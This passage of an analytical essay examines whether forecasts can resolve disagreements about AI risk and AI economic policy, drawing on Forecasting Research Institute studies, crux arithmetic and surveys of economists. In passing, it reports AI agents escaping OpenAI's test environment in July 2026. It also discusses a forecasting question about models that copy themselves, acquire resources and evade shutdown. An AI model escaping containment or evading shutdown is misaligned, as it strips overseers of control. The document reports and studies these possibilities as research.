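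Politicians have interests of their own. According to Axios, about 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI, and a record third of American wealth is in those shares. A slowdown that made them fall would hurt millions of voters. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that many in Washington now regard AI executives as a political liability, so politicians may also not want to be seen helping them. A senator could accept a forecast of catastrophe and still expect to lose more than they would gain by acting on it.

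Interests can also affect leaders' public forecasts. Suppose a chip seller would dismiss the danger 95% of the time if it were small and 80% of the time if it were large. A listener who initially sees a 50% chance that the danger is large should lower that estimate only to about 46% after hearing the dismissal. If the seller would say the same thing in either case, the listener's estimate should not change.

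A leader may also sincerely come to believe what suits him. In the assurance game, racing is the right choice only if a company thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to slow, so a leader who wants to race has a motive to distrust the rival. Amodei holds that careful work can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz says he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei says the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but its shareholders and staff would lose a great deal of money if it did.

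However, one can find a selfish motive for almost any statement about AI, so finding one doesn't show that the statement is false. Huang's reassurances help him sell chips. Amodei's warnings make his products sound powerful, and he acknowledges that people accuse him of hype. Altman's support for a slowdown might help OpenAI, which Karpf says is losing to Anthropic. It makes more sense to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. For example, Altman said after the July break-in that OpenAI had been forced to pause its own training, even though Axios describes him as a leading proponent of going faster.

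A forecasting tool run by outsiders could avoid some of these problems, since the outsiders would have no shares to sell or election to win. Tools from xAI and Google DeepMind would have more trouble avoiding them, because rivals might suspect that the forecasts served the companies' interests.

### What if they mean it?

The rivalry view can make leaders sound more calculating than they are. Amodei supports restricting chip sales to China mainly because he predicts that a country three years behind in AI could be helpless. A leader who believes this may race out of fear of losing, not for profit. If the prediction is wrong, better forecasts could change his mind.

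Sacks's suspicions may also rest on his belief that fear of AI is becoming a panic. Somebody who believes this has to explain why the heads of AI companies keep warning about their own products, and self-interest is an obvious explanation. If Sacks came to think that the danger was serious, he would have less reason to doubt Amodei's motives, so their dispute over motives may partly result from a disagreement about the facts.

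Rivals can also be wrong about each other. Suppose that America and China would each slow down if the other did, but each thinks the other is only 30% likely to do so. Both race because they have misjudged each other. Such a race is one of Finnveden's unforced errors. If both sides already agree on how dangerous AI is, a forecast of the danger would not correct the error. They would need better evidence about each other and a way to check that the other had slowed.

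Forecasters could start with smaller questions about rivals, which resolve within months. For instance, they could estimate the chance that OpenAI or Google DeepMind will adopt a 14-day waiting period by next summer, and whether that chance would be higher if Anthropic extended its own wait to 60 days.

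## Whether people who disagree about AI risk converge when they share evidence

Funders who expect forecasts to bring leaders together assume that sharing evidence brings people's views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice on AI risk, with forecasters and researchers rather than leaders. Both times, the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began.

The first attempt to test this was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither side had moved the other much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025)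 reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

The ideal reasoners of Aumann's theorem would have come closer to agreement than the participants did. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, which is easier to get away with when nobody can check the answer for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between near and distant forecasts can be explained without bias, since anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities would expect little trouble before then. It is harder to explain without bias why they misjudged other people's views.

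### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament, including Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the case for worrying about AI. So the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They called it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they differ and what evidence would change their minds.

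Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two specialists, were sceptics who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The other eleven were worried experts, whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the worried experts.

The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

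At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Even this small change was partly a response to the news. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six worried experts who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were responding to the danger.

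A sample of 22 people is too small to show that argument never works. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly and could defend their views well, so they were presumably harder to persuade than most. But people also resist changing their minds on subjects other than AI. Among the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that an adversarial collaboration had shifted beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

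Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement, starting with the critics' suspicion that the two sides didn't understand each other. They asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. The worried experts could explain why killing every human would be hard, and the sceptics could explain why nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI reliably do what people want.

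Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, though, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that understanding an argument deeply may take more than being able to summarise it.

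### Why one question rarely closes the gap

A more hopeful explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen in the next few years. If they agreed on what an event would mean and differed only over whether it would happen, they could wait to see whether it did. The researchers therefore looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute. Here, that dispute was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

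Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas for forecasting questions. Participants then made forecasts on 33 of them, spending ten minutes on each, and on four questions for an hour each. Nearly all the questions had a deadline of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

Several popular talking points turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median worried expert thought it 80% likely that the American government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and the median sceptic thought it 10% likely. That is a huge difference over a policy that leaders are still fighting about. Yet the median forecasts of catastrophe were the same whether or not the government acted, at 21% for the worried experts and 0.10% for the sceptics. (They may still have thought that testing would help, because a conditional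 forecast doesn't isolate a policy's effect.)

The question about mathematics was not much better at narrowing the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median worried expert gave 10%. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, but by the participants' own figures, such a success should leave their estimates of AI risk where they were when the study ended, at 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried experts.

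The reason so few cruxes work is partly arithmetic. If *c* is the probability someone gives to a "yes", that person's forecast today has to be an average of the two forecasts they might make later:

risk today = *c* × (risk if yes) + (1 − *c*) × (risk if no).

Otherwise they would be expecting to change their mind in a particular direction, and they might as well do it now.

Suppose A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 1%. Both see a 50% chance of a yes on a crux, a question whose answer would change their estimates. If the answer is yes, A would go to 30% and B to 1.8%. If it is no, A would drop to 10% and B to 0.2%. Their gap, now 19 points, would become either 28.2 or 9.8, which average to 19. The expected gap equals the current gap whenever two people give a crux the same probability and one of them would stay higher after either answer. They may learn a lot from the answer, but they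 can't expect it to bring them closer.

It's different if they disagree about the crux itself. Suppose A thinks a yes is 80% likely, and would put the risk at 24% after a yes and 4% after a no. B thinks a yes is only 10% likely, and would put the risk at 10% after a yes and 0% after a no. Today's forecasts are the same as before:

A: 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% = 20%

B: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0% = 1%

Now the gap shrinks whatever happens, from 19 points to 14 after a yes or to 4 after a no. A expects it to average 12, because A expects B's forecast to rise to about 8% on average. B expects it to average 5, because B expects A's to fall to about 6%. On average, each expects their own forecast to stay the same and the other's to move toward it.

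Questions that would settle most of a disagreement are rare between people who are far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if they knew of one, they would already disagree less. A very low forecast also limits how likely a person can consider any event that would raise it substantially. A sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a one-in-ten chance to an event that would raise their forecast to 1%, and at most a one-in-200 chance to one that would raise it to 20%. If they gave either event a higher chance, their current forecast would have to be above 0.1%.

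### The best questions they found

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux in two ways. Its *value of information* is how much one person should expect the answer to change their forecast, up or down. Its *value of discrimination* is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts, and it is negative if the gap should widen. Both scores use logarithms, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a move from 15% to 18%. The researchers also give each score as a percentage of its maximum, which is easier to read. For value of information, the maximum is what someone would learn from being told with certainty whether the catastrophe would happen.

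By that standard, at least half the worried experts had a question worth 5% or more of the oracle's answer, and at least half the sceptics had one worth 9.5% or more. But the two groups' questions were mostly different, so they did little to reduce the disagreement.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the figures for a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a worried expert they call Yael.

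| | Chance of a yes | Risk today | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The researchers average Yael's and Blake's odds to get a 22% chance of a yes. The expected gap is then a little under 22 points, about one point less than today, or a reduction of 5.35% on their logarithmic scale. So the best question that 22 people could find in eight weeks should close about a twentieth of the gap. Blake's forecast would barely change. The gap would narrow if nothing alarming turned up by 2030, because Yael would become a little less worried, but a yes would widen it.

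Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if the question resolved yes, but thought there was only a 1% chance that it would. That chance looks too low now that agents have escaped from OpenAI's test environment, as they did in July 2026, although breaking out of a test is only part of what a yes requires.

Resolving some cruxes should widen the disagreement. One such crux was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would say by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates of the risk. A worried expert called Riley, who put the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. A sceptic called Claire, who put it at one in a billion, wouldn't change her estimate in either case. Both thought the researchers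 probably wouldn't say this, so the likely result is that Riley grows more worried and Claire doesn't.

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics most wanted to know about superforecasters, and worried experts about alignment researchers. So if one camp thinks a forecasting tool belongs to the other, that camp may discount its forecasts, as Claire would discount the five alignment researchers.

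### A thousand years and two pictures of the world

The groups were closer on some long-range questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88%. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of disasters that AI might cause over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

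| When one of these disasters happens | Worried experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up.)

Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried experts' median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics thought that a long tail of jobs would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI.

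How much closer the two sides get when the question covers more outcomes or a longer period depends on how the gap is measured. The worried experts' final median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics'. The ratio falls to less than five for a wider set of disasters by the same date, and to 1.3 over a thousand years. In percentage points, the gap grows from 20 to 27 before falling to 10. Agreement is also easier to reach about the year 3000, because no one will ever have to defend those forecasts.

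The last explanation was that the groups have different worldviews, which extend beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried experts were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas one sceptic complained of "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence".

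Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried experts argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires ten things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance of doing so, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival requires ten things to go right, and each has a 97% chance of doing so, the risk is about 26%. These figures are very close to the two groups' medians at the start of the study. Neither framing is obviously mistaken, and events by 2030 are unlikely to show which is better.

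Karger thinks the evidence supports the explanations for the disagreement that are based on long-range expectations and worldviews. He says he was saddest to give up the explanation based on near-term events.

### Forecasters who watched the same progress

Since 2025, superforecasters have been moving towards the experts without anybody organising a debate. The institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, with members of the public for comparison. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*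 (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups raised their forecasts, but the superforecasters raised theirs faster. The public's forecasts hardly changed, so they fell further below the experts'.

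Experts and superforecasters now differ little on the speed of AI progress. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, which the institute defines as AI that outperforms excellent professionals at almost all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In August 2025, superforecasters were still more cautious than experts on a related question. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reported that experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth of effective computing power behind AI would accelerate threefold by 2029.

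Superforecasters and experts also give similar forecasts for some dangers. In the panel's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

This is better news for the funders than the 2023 study, and it fits what the sceptics said then. They gave little weight to theory but expected to change their minds if they saw AI do alarming things. Three years of watching AI improve may have persuaded them more than eight weeks of argument did.

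However, the panel's experts come from many fields, and their views as a group were never as far from the superforecasters' as those of the worried experts in 2023. AI could also matter as much as electricity without endangering anyone. The institute's summary gives the experts' median forecast, but not the superforecasters', for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so we can't tell from it whether the old gap on extreme risks has closed.

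Many individual forecasts also changed in ways the averages don't show. Between the two surveys, 15% of the experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Members of two groups can therefore still disagree when the groups' averages are nearly the same.

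### Whose forecasts have been accurate so far

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament, and it reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four measures of AI progress, the specialists did better than the superforecasters, though not well. They had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

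On other technologies, the specialists' optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Specialists also overestimated carbon capture by more than superforecasters did. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

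The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose views on existential risk to trust, but the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their level of concern were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. This was a weak test, because it had only 38 questions and many were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

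The superforecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress still weaken one of the sceptics' main arguments from 2023, that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. The sceptics' other main argument, that it is very hard to kill everyone, doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the panel's first report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened in less than a year.

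### How far to trust a number for 2100

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can work out the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases and no tested theory, so they must rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor see no way to find out whose judgment about such an event is good.

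A good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much, because mistakes about rare events barely change the usual scores. If each of a set of possible disasters has a 1% chance of happening, someone who always says 1% will get an average Brier score of 0.0099, and someone who always says 0% will get 0.0100. That difference is 170 times smaller than superforecasters' lead over the best AI model in early 2026, so a forecaster who always gave disasters a 0% chance could still rank near the top.

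Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median answer was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second, a much larger gap than the 167-fold one between sceptics and worried experts.

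The adversarial collaboration had problems of this kind too, although its participants thought for longer and so were presumably steadier. They answered the METR question twice, in slightly different words. The median worried expert put the chance of a yes at 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long version. In both versions, participants also forecast the chance of catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in separate incidents by 2030. The median worried expert's forecast was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long version, which is lower than if the incidents never happened.

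Even careful researchers can misread the answers. The institute's panel predicted what share of its members would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported these shares as the probability of each outcome. Critics objected that someone can be nearly certain that 30% of a panel will choose an answer without believing that the answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the institute corrected the wording.

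Karger concedes that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. He wants forecasts anyway, because politicians who hold hearings on AI risk already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, and they rarely say how large. Published forecasts let people say where they differ. He compares them to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is a little generous, since inflation forecasts can be checked against figures that come out every month.

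Lohn also sees ignorance, rather than chance, as the main difficulty with AI risk. Lohn would still make estimates, but would add measures of belief and plausibility to the usual probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. Better security for AI companies might pass that test. A long slowdown wouldn't, because if there were no danger, it would delay AI's benefits without making anyone safer. A government that followed their advice would therefore treat a slowdown exactly as it would if it believed Huang's 0%, so a leader who refuses to estimate the risk still has to act on some view of it.

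### Waiting for 2030

In 2023 the sceptics and the worried experts had a purely factual disagreement about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. But their forecasts depend on how quickly they think the world changes and how far they trust a long chain of reasoning, and the best test they could devise would close a twentieth of the gap between their forecasts. This is the fifth possibility described at the start, a factual dispute that no forecast can settle in time.

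Someone who belongs to neither camp could learn more from the same test. Imagine a senator who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, and so puts the risk at about 12%. The median worried expert gave the METR question a 25% chance of a yes, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. A yes would therefore favour the worried experts by 25 to 1, and the senator's estimate should double to about 24%. A no would bring it down to about 10%. After a yes, the senator's estimate would move much further than those of Blake or Yael, who have already decided which camp to believe.

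A funder might therefore do better to aim forecasts at undecided leaders than at those already arguing. But the senator assumes that the people who prove right about 2030 are the ones to trust about 2100. The tournament's scores so far don't support this assumption, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave the question open. A sceptic who distrusts long chains of reasoning has reason to distrust this inference too.

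## Whether people with the same forecasts want the same policies

If a trusted tool brought everyone's forecasts together, which eight weeks of argument failed to do, funders hoping to settle disputes would still need people with the same forecasts to want the same policies. To find out whether they do, researchers have to ask the same people what they expect to happen and what they want governments to do about it.

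Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked both questions about the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study funded by Coefficient Giving. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast growth, employment and inequality, first based on their overall view of the future and then assuming that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants also estimated how six policies would affect the economy and said whether they would support each one.

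### The pace of AI and its effects

The economists disagreed widely about how fast AI will improve. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. A good forecasting tool might narrow that gap, but a shared forecast would bring people closer on policy only if they disagree about policy because they expect AI to improve at different rates.

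Karger and colleagues measured this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean. They explain the method with two imaginary forecasters of economic growth in 2030:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

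These two disagree mainly about the pace of progress. If both accepted a tool's forecast of a 25% chance of rapid progress, the first would expect growth of 3.5% and the second 3.3%, which would shrink the gap between their growth forecasts by almost 90%.

The disagreement about pace can be measured by giving both forecasters the same beliefs about effects, so that only their probabilities differ. Their average forecast, which gives more weight to whoever thinks the scenario likelier, is 7.6% growth if progress is rapid and 2.24% if it isn't. The first forecaster's 40% chance of rapid progress then produces an overall forecast of about 4.4%, and the second's 10% produces about 2.8%. Each is about 0.8 points from the midpoint, so disagreement about pace contributes a variance of about 0.65 (the square of that distance), which is 11% of the pooled forecasts' total variance of 6.05.

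The same method splits the rest of the variance between forecasters' disagreement about effects at a given pace and each forecaster's own uncertainty about the pace and the effects. In the table, "participation" is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Share of the variance | Imaginary pair, growth in 2030 | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 | AI experts, participation in 2050 |
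|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the pace | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Disagreement about effects at a given pace | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the pace | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Own uncertainty about effects at a given pace | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |

Among the real economists, disagreement about effects accounts for roughly fifty times as much of the variance in growth forecasts as disagreement about the pace. Disagreement about effects contributes a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, and disagreement about the pace contributes less than 0.1 points.

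The share for pace is small because the economists, though they disagree about pace, don't think it matters much for growth. Their median forecast of annual growth up to 2030 is 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. An economist who raised their probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points would therefore raise their growth forecast by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

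The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel provides a rough check. Its economists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice the figure in the main study, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was the same as in that study, at 2.5%.

So a tool that forecasts only what AI will be able to do addresses the smaller part of this dispute, and could even widen it. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects growth of 2.9% with it and 2% without it. Another gives it a 7% chance, and expects growth of 4.5% with it and 3% without it. Their overall forecasts are about 2.2% and 3.1%. If both accept the tool's estimate of 14%, the first forecast falls to about 2.1% and the second rises to about 3.2%, so the gap grows from 0.9 points to 1.1.

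A forecasting tool could be more useful if it predicted how quickly companies will adopt AI and what will happen to the workers it replaces. The economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow adoption, and pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some of this can be tested before 2030. The median economist expects generative AI to assist with 8% of working hours by then if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid, up from about 3% in 2024.

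Beliefs about different effects of AI are also correlated. Sixteen of the economists expected rapid progress to bring growth of at least 5% by 2030. Their median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress was 46.6%, against 58% among the other economists. The first group seems to expect AI to replace a large part of the workforce, while the second seems to expect the economy to absorb it as it absorbed earlier inventions. As with the sceptics and the worried experts, correcting one of these expectations may not change the rest.

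Amodei has warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. The median economist expects 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI surpasses people at most tasks by then. If a tool convinced those economists that Amodei is right about the technology, most of them would still think he is wrong about unemployment.

### Is the disagreement really about AI after all?

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, had reached the opposite conclusion, that forecasters mostly share the same economics and differ because they expect very different AI. Cunningham collected published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, such as the 1.5 percentage points that Goldman Sachs predicted in March 2023 and the 2.8 points that three economists predicted that May. Others range much more widely. Daron Acemoglu, whom Karger and colleagues cite as the leading sceptic, expects AI to add about 0.07 points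 a year to productivity growth, while some theorists describe economies in which AI automates research and growth keeps accelerating.

Cunningham and Karger may both be right, but about different people. People who expect explosive growth and people who expect almost none are probably imagining AI with different capabilities. The 69 economists in the survey all considered the same three scenarios, and few of them expected explosive growth in any of them. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample, and perhaps their rapid scenario, may leave out the most extreme beliefs about AI. If Amodei's "country of geniuses" would be far more capable than the AI in the rapid scenario, his dispute with the economists is partly about capabilities.

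The scenarios also combine mental and physical abilities. Of two economists who both considered "rapid progress", one may have pictured capable robots and the other brilliant software with clumsy robots. The method would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues doubt that this happened much, because the participants who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software than in robotics.

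The calculation also merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so it treats disagreement over which will happen as disagreement about effects. But the median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points. Given how far apart the economists' probabilities are, the merging can explain only about 2 of the 16.1 percentage points. The researchers also displayed past growth rates prominently next to the questions, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates. If so, the survey understates how much growth people expect from rapid AI progress, and therefore how much the pace of progress matters.

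### Six policies

The disputes that funders want to shrink are about policy, so the second half of the survey is more directly relevant. These are the economists' median forecasts for each policy's effect by 2030, in percentage points, and the share of economists and of the public who would support it:

| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
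|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers at risk from automation | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance for them | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| A "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| A basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| A tax on the electricity used by large AI operations | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| A guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +1 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

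The economists expected a job guarantee to raise labor force participation more than any other policy would, but it was the policy they liked least. Most supported better unemployment insurance, though they expected it to affect neither growth nor participation. Members of the public were about four times as likely as economists to want a job guarantee, although the two groups' overall forecasts for the economy were nearly the same. For example, the median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.4% among the public and 2.5% among economists.

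Karger and colleagues infer that economists choose policies mainly for reasons other than the policies' effects on growth and participation. Participants forecast only those two effects of each policy, and people care about many others, so the finding doesn't show that economists and the public have different values.

Some of the economists commented on whether a job guarantee would produce useful work, which participation figures don't measure. One called the guarantee "expensive make-work", and others doubted that the government could find useful things for people to do. An economist who expects the jobs to be pointless and a voter who expects them to be useful may want the same things from a public programme. Their disagreement is factual, and evidence from existing job schemes could help settle it.

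The groups' forecasts differed somewhat even on the two measured effects. The public expected the job guarantee to raise labor force participation by two percentage points, while economists expected one. There are about 270 million Americans aged 16 or over, so the difference is about 2.7 million people. The public also expected a small gain in economic growth.

The median economist and the median member of the public both expected a tax on AI's electricity use to have no effect on growth or participation, but 55.2% of the public supported it, compared with 30.5% of economists. Nearly 46% of economists opposed it. The median economist also expected unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, but economists were twice as likely to support it as the tax. Some said it would steady people's incomes after they lose a job, an effect the survey could have asked them to forecast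 but didn't.

Expected effects on growth explain the AI experts' answers even less well. They expected the Manhattan Project to add at least 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, more than the economists expected, yet only 34.6% supported it. They expected the electricity tax to reduce growth slightly, yet 42.3% supported it, a larger share than among the economists. Perhaps some of them would give up a little growth for slower or safer AI. Karger and colleagues suggest that the low support for the Manhattan Project may instead reflect the experts' distrust of government to direct research. That distrust is largely a prediction about how government will perform. How much growth to give up for a safer technology depends on values and risk appetite as well as the size of the danger.

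Comparing group medians can't show whether the 13.7% of economists who supported the job guarantee were the ones who expected the most from it. If they were, support would follow forecasts quite closely among economists.

A better test would first ask each participant which effects matter to them, then collect forecasts for all of those effects. If two people gave the same forecasts for everything on both their lists and still wanted different policies, their dispute wouldn't be factual. A funder could try this with a few dozen officials before paying for a tool, and would also learn which forecasts the officials want.

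### Economists' values in 1996

An older survey, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba's *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998), measured values directly. In the summer of 1996, the researchers wrote to specialists at 40 leading American universities, and 65 labour economists and 69 public-finance economists replied. The researchers asked for opinions on 13 policies, such as a higher minimum wage or petrol tax, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour). They also asked for estimates of the facts that seemed relevant, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose, and then about values, including how far the government should redistribute income and whether individuals or society should be responsible for people's welfare.

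The specialists disagreed on policy about as much as they would have if they had marked the scale at random. The median standard deviations in the two surveys were 28.5 and 29.3, and answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of 28.9. The petrol tax was the only policy on which at least three-quarters of the respondents took the same side.

Fuchs and colleagues found that economists' policy opinions were usually more closely related to their values than to their estimates of the facts. This contradicts Friedman's view that disputes over economic policy come mostly from different predictions. Similarly, in an earlier survey by Fuchs, 50 health economists largely agreed about what determines people's health and how much treatment costs, but disagreed a great deal about health policy. Their few factual disagreements did not seem to contribute to the policy disputes.

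The minimum wage was Friedman's main example. The median labour economist thought that raising it by 10% would cut teenage employment by 1%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from a fall of 3% to no change. Opinions on raising it centred on 50, which was neutral, and the middle half ran from 37 to 76. The economists had decades of research on the question by then, so it was a promising case for facts to settle a policy dispute.

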